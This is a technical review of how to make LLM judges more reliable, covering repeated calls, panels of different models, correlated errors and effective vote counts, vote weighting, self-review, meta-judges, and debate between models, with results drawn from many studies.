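Judges differ greatly in how much random error averaging can remove. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, pairwise verdicts flipped on 13.6% of repeats on average, but on more than 20% of repeats for 28% of the questions. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared three runs of each judge using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means identical scores. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 reached 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 0.507, while Qwen 3 came close to 0.8 on a set of summaries. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores on 94% of items across three runs at temperature 0, so averaging those runs would have changed little.

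Some of this randomness comes from the developer's settings. Sunkavalli found that a temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Setting the temperature to 0 is therefore a cheaper way to get stable scores than averaging repeated calls. In Lail's test, a single call was about equally accurate at every temperature, but averaging eight calls added 9.8 points at temperature 1 and only 4.6 at temperature 0, so it makes sense to leave the temperature up when averaging.

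Repetition is most useful when a decision depends on one output, such as which of four answers to show a user. A benchmark average already covers many outputs, which cancels out much of the random error. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty due to the judge was small compared with the full range of model scores, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. Even when models are that close, the money may be better spent on collecting more responses than on repeating the judge. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between a model's different responses to the same question as between repeated judgments of one response.

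The price depends on how the provider charges for input. Lail's eight calls cost five times the baseline instead of eight times because each group of eight was a single request for eight replies, and the provider charged for the prompt once. Longer prompts increase the saving. At the same prices and reply lengths, judging a 20,000-token record of an agent's work eight times in one request would cost only about 1.25 times as much as judging it once. Eight separate requests would cost eight times as much, unless the provider discounts repeated input. Long reasoning raises the price again because every reply needs its own reasoning.

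Three calls are a sensible starting point. With GPT-5.4, three calls gave about 68% of the improvement from eight, and five gave 86%. The eighth call added only 0.1 points. Before adopting repeated calls, a developer can rerun the judge a few times on a few dozen outputs. If the scores hardly change, one call is enough. If they do change, the developer should check the averaged scores against correct labels, counting ties separately, to see whether the extra calls improve the judge's choices.

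Averaging more calls also doesn't make one model judge the same way as another. With one call per answer, GPT-5.4 mini chose the same winner as the full model's eight-call average in 65.1% of cases. Agreement rose to 77.5% with five calls and 78.7% with eight. Lail attributes most of the remaining disagreement to systematic differences between the two models.

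## Panels of different models

A panel has several different models judge the same output separately, then combines their verdicts by a vote or an average. Repeating a call to one model doesn't remove that model's systematic error, but models from different developers may make different mistakes. If one judge overrates an answer because it is long or sounds confident, the others can then outvote it.

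The mathematical case for this goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters err independently and each is right with the same probability p, where p is above one half, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

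For nine judges that are each right 68% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least five of them are. Adding the probabilities of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes gives

0.192 + 0.272 + 0.248 + 0.132 + 0.031 = 0.875

If judges are each right 68% of the time and their errors are independent, three of them together would be right 76% of the time, and nine would be right 87.5% of the time. Independence here means that once you know the correct answer, learning that one judge erred doesn't help you predict whether another did. If all nine judges always erred on the same items, the panel would be right 68% of the time, the same as a single judge.

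### The 2024 proposal

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made panels popular with *Replacing Judges with Juries*, which compared a panel of three fairly small models from three developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. On question-answering datasets, each judge decided whether an answer matched a human-written reference answer, and the panel took a majority vote. On difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers, each judge scored answers against a baseline, and the panel averaged the scores.

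The table shows Cohen's kappa with human labels on three of the question-answering datasets.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets. It beat its own best member by only 0.014 and 0.004 on two of them and scored 0.006 lower on the third. Differences that small could be due to chance. GPT-4 did poorly on Natural Questions partly because of the prompt. When the researchers told it not to "overthink", its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5.

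On Chatbot Arena, the panel's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.883 for its two best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4.

Verga and colleagues also wanted to reduce the effect of self-preference. On questions that require several searches, they compared each judge's accuracy figures for the models with those from human graders. The differences had a standard deviation of 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel, the smallest of any judge. On another set of questions, each judge scored its own answers most generously, but in a panel of three it has only one vote.

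All these models are obsolete, and checking an answer against a reference is one of the easier tasks for a judge. The study is still the one usually cited for the claim that several models judge better than one.

### Counting effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested that claim with nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged items from three datasets. Two of them, MNLI and SNLI, test language inference, in which the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. Every item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. He drew 1,000 items from each dataset,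 split equally among those on which people agreed strongly, moderately and weakly.

Kohli marked each judge's answer to each item as 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then computed the correlation between these marks for each of the 36 pairs of judges. A correlation of 1 means that two judges fail on exactly the same items, and 0 means that their failures are unrelated. On MNLI, the average correlation over all pairs, φ, was 0.391.

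As with repeated calls, averaging n independent votes reduces the variance of the error from σ² to σ²/n. The average of k votes whose errors have correlation φ has a larger variance, σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges with φ = 0.391, n_eff is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the panel is about as informative as two independent judges. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more judges with the same average correlation could never make the panel as informative as three independent ones.

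| Judges on the panel | Effective votes, φ = 0.391 | Effective votes, φ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| 32 | 2.44 | 4.44 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5.00 |

Halving the correlation would help far more than tripling the size of the panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested a larger panel in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and found that 32 models gave between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same three datasets. The MNLI figure, 1.97, is lower than the table predicts for 32 judges and implies an average correlation of about 0.49, so their judges were even more correlated than Kohli's nine. They also note that the count depends on the panel's purpose. When the goal was to reproduce how the 100 people's labels were distributed, the 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

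Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous items, because any judge is likely to miss the majority label where people disagree. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the 100 available, and got 5.8 effective votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The simulated people don't influence one another, so their correlation can only come from the items' ambiguity. By the same formula, these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.08 and 0.16, against 0.39 and 0.33 for the models. By this rough measure, ambiguity could explain a fifth of the models' correlation on MNLI and half of it on AlphaNLI.

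Rewording the MNLI prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature hardly changed the panel's number of effective votes, which was between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

### The panel against its best member

Kohli also simulated how the panel would have done if its members had the same error rates but erred independently. The table also includes the answer pairs from the original RewardBench.

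| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge beat the panel on three datasets and was level with it on the fourth, where the panel's 0.2-point lead is smaller than the share of items decided by tie-breaks. The simulated figure for MNLI is higher than the 87.5% from Condorcet's theorem mainly because MNLI has three labels. Wrong votes can split between two labels, so the correct label can win with only four of nine votes.

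RewardBench is the most relevant of the four because the models evaluate another model's output, whereas on the other three they classify sentences. The objection about ambiguous items also doesn't apply to RewardBench, and the panel had the fewest effective votes there.

Unanimous agreement among the nine judges was weaker evidence of a correct label than it would have been if the judges were independent. All nine gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). The simulation with independent judges predicted an error rate of about 0.02%. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than the others, since the panel was wrong on 37% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

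On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels. Voting cannot recover a correct label that no judge chose, so with a total of 51 such failures in 1,000 items, the panel's accuracy could not exceed 94.9% under any voting rule. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this ceiling for 67 models that answered questions instead of judging answers. Every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The average correlation, and the effective number of votes calculated from it, can therefore understate how often all members of a panel fail together, although 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

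### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Verga and colleagues compared their 2024 panel with GPT-4 and with each member separately, though Kohli writes that they compared it with the average judge. Kohli is still right that a panel's advantage depends on which judge it is compared with. In Kohli's own data, the nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI and the panel scored 72.0%, which is 4.5 points above the average judge but barely above the best one.

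Panels do best when their members are about equally good, as the three small models of 2024 were on Natural Questions. When one member is much better, the others can outvote it when it is right. Suppose three independent judges are right 84%, 70% and 70% of the time. At least two of them are right in

0.84 × 0.70 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.84 × 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.16 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.843

of the cases, which is barely better than the best judge alone. Any positive correlation between their errors could wipe out that advantage. This is probably what happened on SNLI, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 6.5 points ahead of the panel. On MNLI, removing any one of six of the nine judges made the panel more accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, by 1.3 points.

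But a developer needs correct labels to find out which judge is best. Kohli picked the best judge on each dataset using the same labels he scored it against, which slightly overstates its accuracy. The best judge also varied by dataset. On MNLI it was Qwen3-32B, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right only 68.3% of the time, so a developer who had chosen Claude for its results on SNLI would have done worse than the panel. A panel is a reasonable hedge against picking a poor judge when no labels are available, but once a developer has a few hundred, it makes sense to check whether one member does better alone.

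### How alike the models' mistakes are

Kohli's result is less surprising given the findings of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of over 350 models from two public leaderboards, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. If models picked among the wrong options at random, they would choose the same one a third of the time on the first leaderboard, HELM, and 12.7% of the time on the second, from Hugging Face. The actual rates were 60% and 42.3%. Part of the excess is probably due to the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

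Pairs of models from the same developer agreed more often on their mistakes, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers. On HELM, having the same developer raised this agreement by 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes many variants of the same open models, a shared developer or architecture mattered more than either model's accuracy.

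Choosing a panel is difficult because the most accurate candidates tend to be the most alike. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the theorems' two conditions, competent voters and independent voters, are fundamentally in tension. Kohli saw the same pattern when he kept only the best judge from each model family. The remaining seven judges gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than all nine had given.

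Kim and colleagues also studied the use of one model's answers as the key for grading other models. A judge used this way accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Each judge they tested overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

Choosing models from different families helps only a little. In Kohli's study, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models assess true and false claims, and used probes to read the models' verdicts from their activations. Pairing models from different families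 lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A simple example shows why the effect is so small. Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false claims. A correlation of φ between their errors adds φ × 0.2 × 0.8, which brings the total to 9.8% when φ is 0.36 and 8.2% when it is 0.26. If φ stayed at 0.36 but each judge accepted only 15% of false claims, the total would be 6.8%.

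### Weighting the votes

A simple majority counts every judge's vote equally. Kohli tried three alternatives. One weighted each judge by its accuracy on labelled items, which gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. Another, a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs no labels. It estimates the correct answers from the votes, uses them to estimate each judge's error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. It gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost 1.3 on MNLI. The method assumes that judges make errors independently, so when several make the same mistake, it can count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

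The third alternative used labels to find weights that reduce the influence of judges with correlated errors. It raised the panel's accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that no weighting can make a panel worth about 2.2 independent votes worth three. The formula for n_eff doesn't support that conclusion, because it applies only to an equally weighted average. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 on MNLI, so unequal weights could in principle do better if there were enough data to estimate them.

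Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate the dependence between judges without labels. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j votes yes and 0 when it votes no, their most general rule adds up

b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

and answers yes if the total is zero or more. The aⱼ are weights for single votes, and the bⱼₖ are corrections for pairs of judges that both vote yes. If two judges each have a weight of 1 and their correction is −0.8, two yes votes count as 1.2 instead of 2. The correction can also be positive, when a particular pair agrees mainly on items where yes is correct.

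With six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, this rule was right 90% of the time on whether a passage answers a question, 79% on whether a comment is toxic and 68% on whether a summary is correct. A weighted majority that assumes the judges are independent was right 82%, 72% and 61% of the time. These gains are much larger than any of Kohli's, but they came from different datasets. They also required 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items, so a developer with only a hundred outputs to judge could not expect the same.

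*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the output's true quality and hidden influences, such as the output's length, that affect several judges at once. The method estimates these factors from the pattern of scores and keeps the one it identifies as quality. On six datasets with numerical scores from 11 to 20 small models, CARE's average error was 5% to 33% lower than that of a plain average. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, is relative to a majority vote on one dataset. On that dataset, the plain average also beat the majority vote, and CARE's error was 9% lower than the plain average's. On six datasets with yes/no or pairwise verdicts, one version of CARE beat both the majority vote and the plain average every time, while another did worse than the majority vote on three.

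Without labels, it is hard to tell quality from bias. By default, the scoring version of CARE treats the strongest factor shared by the judges' scores as quality. If nearly all the judges favour long answers and barely penalise mistakes, that factor could be length. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings.

Both papers compare ways of combining votes, but their main results don't include the best single judge, which usually beat panels on Kohli's data. It therefore remains unclear whether better weighting would let panels beat that judge.

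### Choosing the jurors

The members of a panel can matter as much as their weights. Li, Yu and Li evaluated every possible panel of five and of seven judges from their pool of 32, on the three inference datasets and a set of toxic comments. In all eight cases, some other panel was more accurate than the panel of the most accurate individual judges. Replacing one or two members of that panel raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. When the researchers also looked for less correlated errors, they replaced judges ranked among the six most accurate with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The judges they removed had mostly given the same verdicts as the other strong judges. But the researchers chose the panels and measured the gains on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

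A panel can also change from case to case. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Jury-on-Demand, which starts from ten judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B. For each judge, a small statistical model trained on human labels uses features of the text, such as length, readability and topic, to predict whether that judge's score will be close to a person's. For each new output, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability. If three selected judges have predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

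One task was to score how well retrieved documents support an answer. The table shows Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 means identical order, with the human scores.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.63 |
| All ten judges, fixed weights fitted to human scores | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

The plain average again did worse than the best single judge. A weighted average, with fixed weights fitted to human scores, did better than that judge, and choosing jurors for each case improved the result slightly more. Jury-on-Demand also had the highest average correlation on the other five combinations of task and quality. Its lead over the best single judge was 0.12 on one dataset but only 0.01 on another, where results varied by about 0.08 between runs.

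The system's choice of jurors reflected real differences between the judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the others on short answers but too often gave full marks to long, unsupported ones, and the system chose it much less often for long answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether a summary stayed true to its source but one of the worst at judging whether the summary was complete.

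Chen had less success with a related idea, choosing the best model to answer each question. Of the four methods tested, the best achieved 9% of the possible gain, with a margin of error that included zero, and two did worse than always using the strongest model. Chen argues that a question contains little information about which model will answer it correctly. A judge's reliability may be easier to predict because the predictor also sees the answer, including its length, but nobody has compared the two tasks directly.

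Jury-on-Demand needs human scores for every task and quality it covers. Li, Wang and colleagues used 60% of their labelled data to train the predictors and another 20% to choose the settings, including the number of jurors. Only some of what the system learned carried over to subject areas missing from its training data. A developer who moves to a new field may therefore need new labels, and should use some of them to check whether the jury still beats the best single judge.

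## Judges that review or debate one another

The members of a panel vote without seeing one another's verdicts. In other setups, a later model call reads an earlier judge's verdict and can change it. The simplest of these adds a second-level judge, which reviews the first judge's verdict and reasoning.

A second-level judge usually receives everything the first judge had (the instructions, the criteria and the judged output), plus the first judge's explanation and verdict. It can confirm or replace that verdict, so it may correct an error, leave one in place or introduce a new one.

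Suppose the first judge is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer fixes a share f of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share s of the right ones. Then:

accuracy after review = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

The table applies this to 1,000 yes/no verdicts and a reviewer that fixes 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right verdicts.

| First judge's accuracy | Errors fixed | Right verdicts spoiled | Accuracy after review |
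|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 160 | 30 | 73.0% |
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 96% | 16 | 48 | 92.8% |

The same reviewer raises a poor judge's accuracy by 13 percentage points and lowers an excellent judge's by three. Review raises accuracy only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the first judge's accuracy, f is the probability that the reviewer changes a wrong verdict, and s is the probability that it changes a right one. If the first judge is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one, and at 96%, more than 24 times as likely.

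### A second look by the same model

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested second-level judges as part of a comparison of 37 models and five prompts. The judges gave one of two verdicts on each of 534 cases, which were divided into eight sets. In six sets, they decided whether a model's output was undesirable, for example because it encouraged harm, contained personal information or showed that an attack on the model's safety training had worked. In the other two, they decided whether two statements meant the same thing and whether an answer was true.

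Two of the prompts were plain instructions, one asking for the verdict first and the other for the explanation first. A third added detailed rules. The fourth, which the paper calls "chain of thought", combined the detailed rules with worked examples, so it mainly tested the effect of examples. The fifth told the judge to write its own answer, compare it with the judged output and check its own reasoning.

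The researchers excluded seven models that could not reliably produce the requested format. After a trial on part of the data, they kept 12 models and three prompts for the full test. GPT-4o with worked examples had the highest F1 score, 0.96. Models with at least 32 billion parameters generally did best with the longer prompts, while most smaller ones did better with the plain prompt or the detailed rules. Asking for the verdict first was slightly worse on average, especially for small models, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues found the opposite in most of their settings. Prompting judges to write their own answer gave worse and less consistent results than the detailed rules, and cost more.

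For the second-level test, six models reviewed their own verdicts from the three remaining prompts. Nearly all of the 18 combinations of model and prompt got worse, and the few exceptions improved only minimally. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost 0.01 in average F1, which could easily be chance on 534 cases. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B lost the most. Their largest drops were from 0.87 to 0.59 and from 0.90 to 0.72, according to an automated summary of *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, but these figures should be checked against the paper's charts before they are quoted. Qwen also made many more formatting errors as a reviewer, so the longer task may have been too hard for it.

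The reviewer's prompt may have made things worse. The reviewer had to decide whether to confirm or overturn before writing any reasons, and had to explain its decision only if it overturned.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and each reviewed only its own verdicts. One person labelled every case, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with that person. The results are good evidence against asking a small model to check its own verdicts, but they do not show how a different or stronger reviewer would perform.

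Huang and colleagues had found much the same in 2023, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, when they asked models to review their own answers to reasoning problems. According to Biskupski and Kleber, models without outside feedback often failed to improve their answers and frequently made them worse, although GPT-4 deteriorated less than weaker models. Huang and colleagues suggested that the first answer already fits the task well, and that asking the model to reconsider only disturbs it.

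Later work suggests that a reviewer can help if it rarely intervenes. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which a language model read the full record of a debate between models and decided whether to overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its changes were correct, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points. A small classifier that He and colleagues trained to be cautious was right in 81.2% of its changes. For yes/no verdicts, a reviewer raises accuracy if more than half of its changes are correct, however few it makes.

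### Meta-judges

A second-level judge is one kind of meta-judge, a model that evaluates other judges' verdicts. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work. Some meta-judges score each verdict and its explanation, others compare two verdicts on the same output, and others read a set of verdicts before giving a final one.

Scoring verdicts lets a system discard weak ones. In a system by Li and colleagues (2025), several models score a judge's verdict against a rubric, either separately or after a discussion, and only verdicts above a threshold are kept. Silva and colleagues report that this improved precision on JudgeBench by more than 15%, and by 8% over a single meta-judge. Precision here is the share of kept verdicts that are right. It can rise while the number of correct verdicts falls, because discarded cases no longer count.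 If a judge is right on 70 of 100 cases and the filter keeps 50 verdicts, 43 of them right, precision is 86%, but the filter has discarded 27 correct verdicts and half the cases still need a decision.

*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) tested two ways for a meta-judge to turn several verdicts into one. In the "select" version, the meta-judge summarises the verdicts and picks the best one. In the "conclude" version, it combines them into a new verdict. According to Silva and colleagues, the meta-judges were about as consistent as a single judge under tests for bias, with only a modest improvement in position bias despite several extra calls.

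The survey also reports much larger gains from Meta-Rewarding, in which one model writes answers, judges them and then judges its own judgments. The model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But Meta-Rewarding retrains the model, and the win rate measures the quality of its answers, so the gain is not evidence that adding a meta-judge to an existing judge makes the verdicts more accurate.

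### Verdict, a library for call stacks

*VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) describes Verdict, an open-source library for combining these methods. Its building blocks, called units, each have a prompt, a model, a scale, and fixed input and output formats. One unit can write an argument, another can judge it and a third can average the scores. The library checks that each unit's output fits the next unit's input, which prevents many formatting failures in chains of calls.

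In a Verdict debate, conversation units take turns arguing for opposing answers, another unit joins their messages into one transcript, and a judge unit reads it and picks a winner. Other designs use independent judges instead of a debate, or have a verifier check each judge before a final unit combines the results.

| Test | Design | Verdict | GPT-4o alone | Best other judge listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
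| XSTest (is a request safe?) | Reasoning step, two judges, average | 96.44% | 96.00% | o1, 96.00% |
| JudgeBench | Four arguments, one judge (all GPT-4o) | 63.55% | 56.57% | o1-preview, 75.43% |
| ExpertQA (is an answer factual?) | Three judges, each with a verifier, maximum | 79.17% | 64.67% | o1, 69.91% |

XSTest has 450 prompts, so Verdict's lead there is two prompts. On JudgeBench, four GPT-4o calls argued for and against the two answers before a fifth judged them, and accuracy rose by seven points. The paper says that only the o1 models did better, but its table also shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead, at 64.29%.

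The ExpertQA result is the most impressive, and it seems to contradict Biskupski and Kleber because GPT-4o was checking its own verdicts. But the design also added two more judges, asked for explanations and took the highest of the three verdicts. With yes/no verdicts, this means one "yes" is enough, which makes the system more lenient. If GPT-4o was too strict, the added leniency alone would raise accuracy. Kalra and Tang did not test the parts separately, so we don't know how much the verifier contributed.

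The first version of the paper's abstract claimed state-of-the-art or nearly state-of-the-art results. A later version calls the performance competitive, which fits the table better. The models in the comparison are now old. The authors work for Haize Labs, which offers these judge systems through a paid or hosted interface.

### Debate among judges

In a debate, judges read one another's reasons and can then change their own verdicts. The best-known system for evaluating text this way is ChatEval (Chan and colleagues, 2023). Each agent (a model call with its own instructions) receives a role, such as critic, scientist or member of the general public. The agents can respond one after another, each seeing what the others have just said, or all at once, each seeing only the previous round. In a third version, a summariser condenses each round for the next. After a fixed number of turns, the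 system combines the agents' verdicts by vote or average. Chan and colleagues found that the agents needed different roles, and that giving them all the same one could make the results worse.

A debate can also strengthen the judges' initial biases. *Judging with Many Minds* found that after the first round of debate, verdicts became less consistent under every type of bias it tested, and they showed little sign of recovering in later rounds.

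Debate between judges of unequal ability can greatly improve on their first-round accuracy and still do no better than the stronger judge alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) paired judges for up to three rounds of debate on LLMBar. The small model Qwen3-4B and the much stronger GLM-5.1 gained 24 points between the first round and the last and finished at 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself. Pairs of similar or equally strong judges gained only 0.5 to 5 points.

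Even those gains are uncertain. The program counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and replaced an unreadable later verdict with the previous one. It did not log how often this happened. If the small models often wrote unreadable verdicts in the first round, part of the apparent improvement came from better formatting. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend storing every raw reply.

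### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different kind of debate in 2018 to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that a debater could expose a false claim the judge would have missed alone.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) applies debate to errors in a model's response. Each debater is prompted to argue an assigned side with evidence that would settle the matter, such as a counterexample or an exact quotation from the task. The debaters can reason privately, but the judge reads only their arguments.

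Whether debate helps a judge depends heavily on what the debaters know. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main experiments. Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debates without hidden information, and judges in these debates did not consistently do better than a judge that answered the question directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

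Carro and colleagues then ran their own debates on 100 statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, and the judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

| Judge | Before | After |
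|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The two models in the table judged without an assigned belief. The change for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068), and the gains for people and for GPT-5.2 are only just statistically significant. Most other model judges had no comparable gain.

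The paper's title contrasts people with models, but the two groups also differed in their initial accuracy. People began below 50%, so there were many errors to fix and few right verdicts to overturn. Even after the debate, they were right only slightly more often than chance. The two models began near 85%, so a debate could help them only if it overturned wrong verdicts at a much higher rate than right ones.

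Using several model judges to evaluate the debate did not significantly improve accuracy, whether they voted right away or discussed it first. When similar judges discussed the debate, those initially in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. This pattern reversed when the judges were diverse.

Some systems use weak debaters and a strong judge instead. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) had two small models exchange feedback once on questions about social norms, with Gemma-2-27B settling disagreements. This setup beat the single models in 20 of 21 settings. Most of the debaters also improved individually, so the gain did not come only from the judge. But Gemma alone scored 79.2%, and a debate has to beat that score to justify the extra model calls. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026)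 likewise found that a strong judge raised the accuracy of debates between small models on multiple-choice questions. The benefit shrank on legal and multi-step tasks and when the debaters were stronger.

### Debate or vote

Most debate systems end in a vote, so their advantage over a single model could come from the vote alone. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of debate. They had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks and took a majority vote on the initial answers. The copies then read one another's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before a second vote.

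| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

These are averages for the version in which every copy sees all the others. Two rounds of debate needed three times as many calls as the plain vote and did worse. For Qwen, the whole difference came from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%; both averaged about 73% on the other six benchmarks. For Llama, the vote was still 2.5 points ahead when arithmetic was excluded.

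Only one of the seven benchmarks, HH-RLHF, resembles the work of an LLM judge, since the task is to pick which of two replies people preferred. Debate did slightly better than the vote on it for both models. But all these scores were between 48% and 54%, close to guessing, so they are weak evidence about debate among competent judges.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent's belief works like a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and every answer the agent sees adds one to a count. Suppose each of five agents starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be right. After adding them, the agent's belief is

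(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

If four answers happen to be right, the belief rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5. These changes cancel out on average. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale:

E[pₜ | beliefs in round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁

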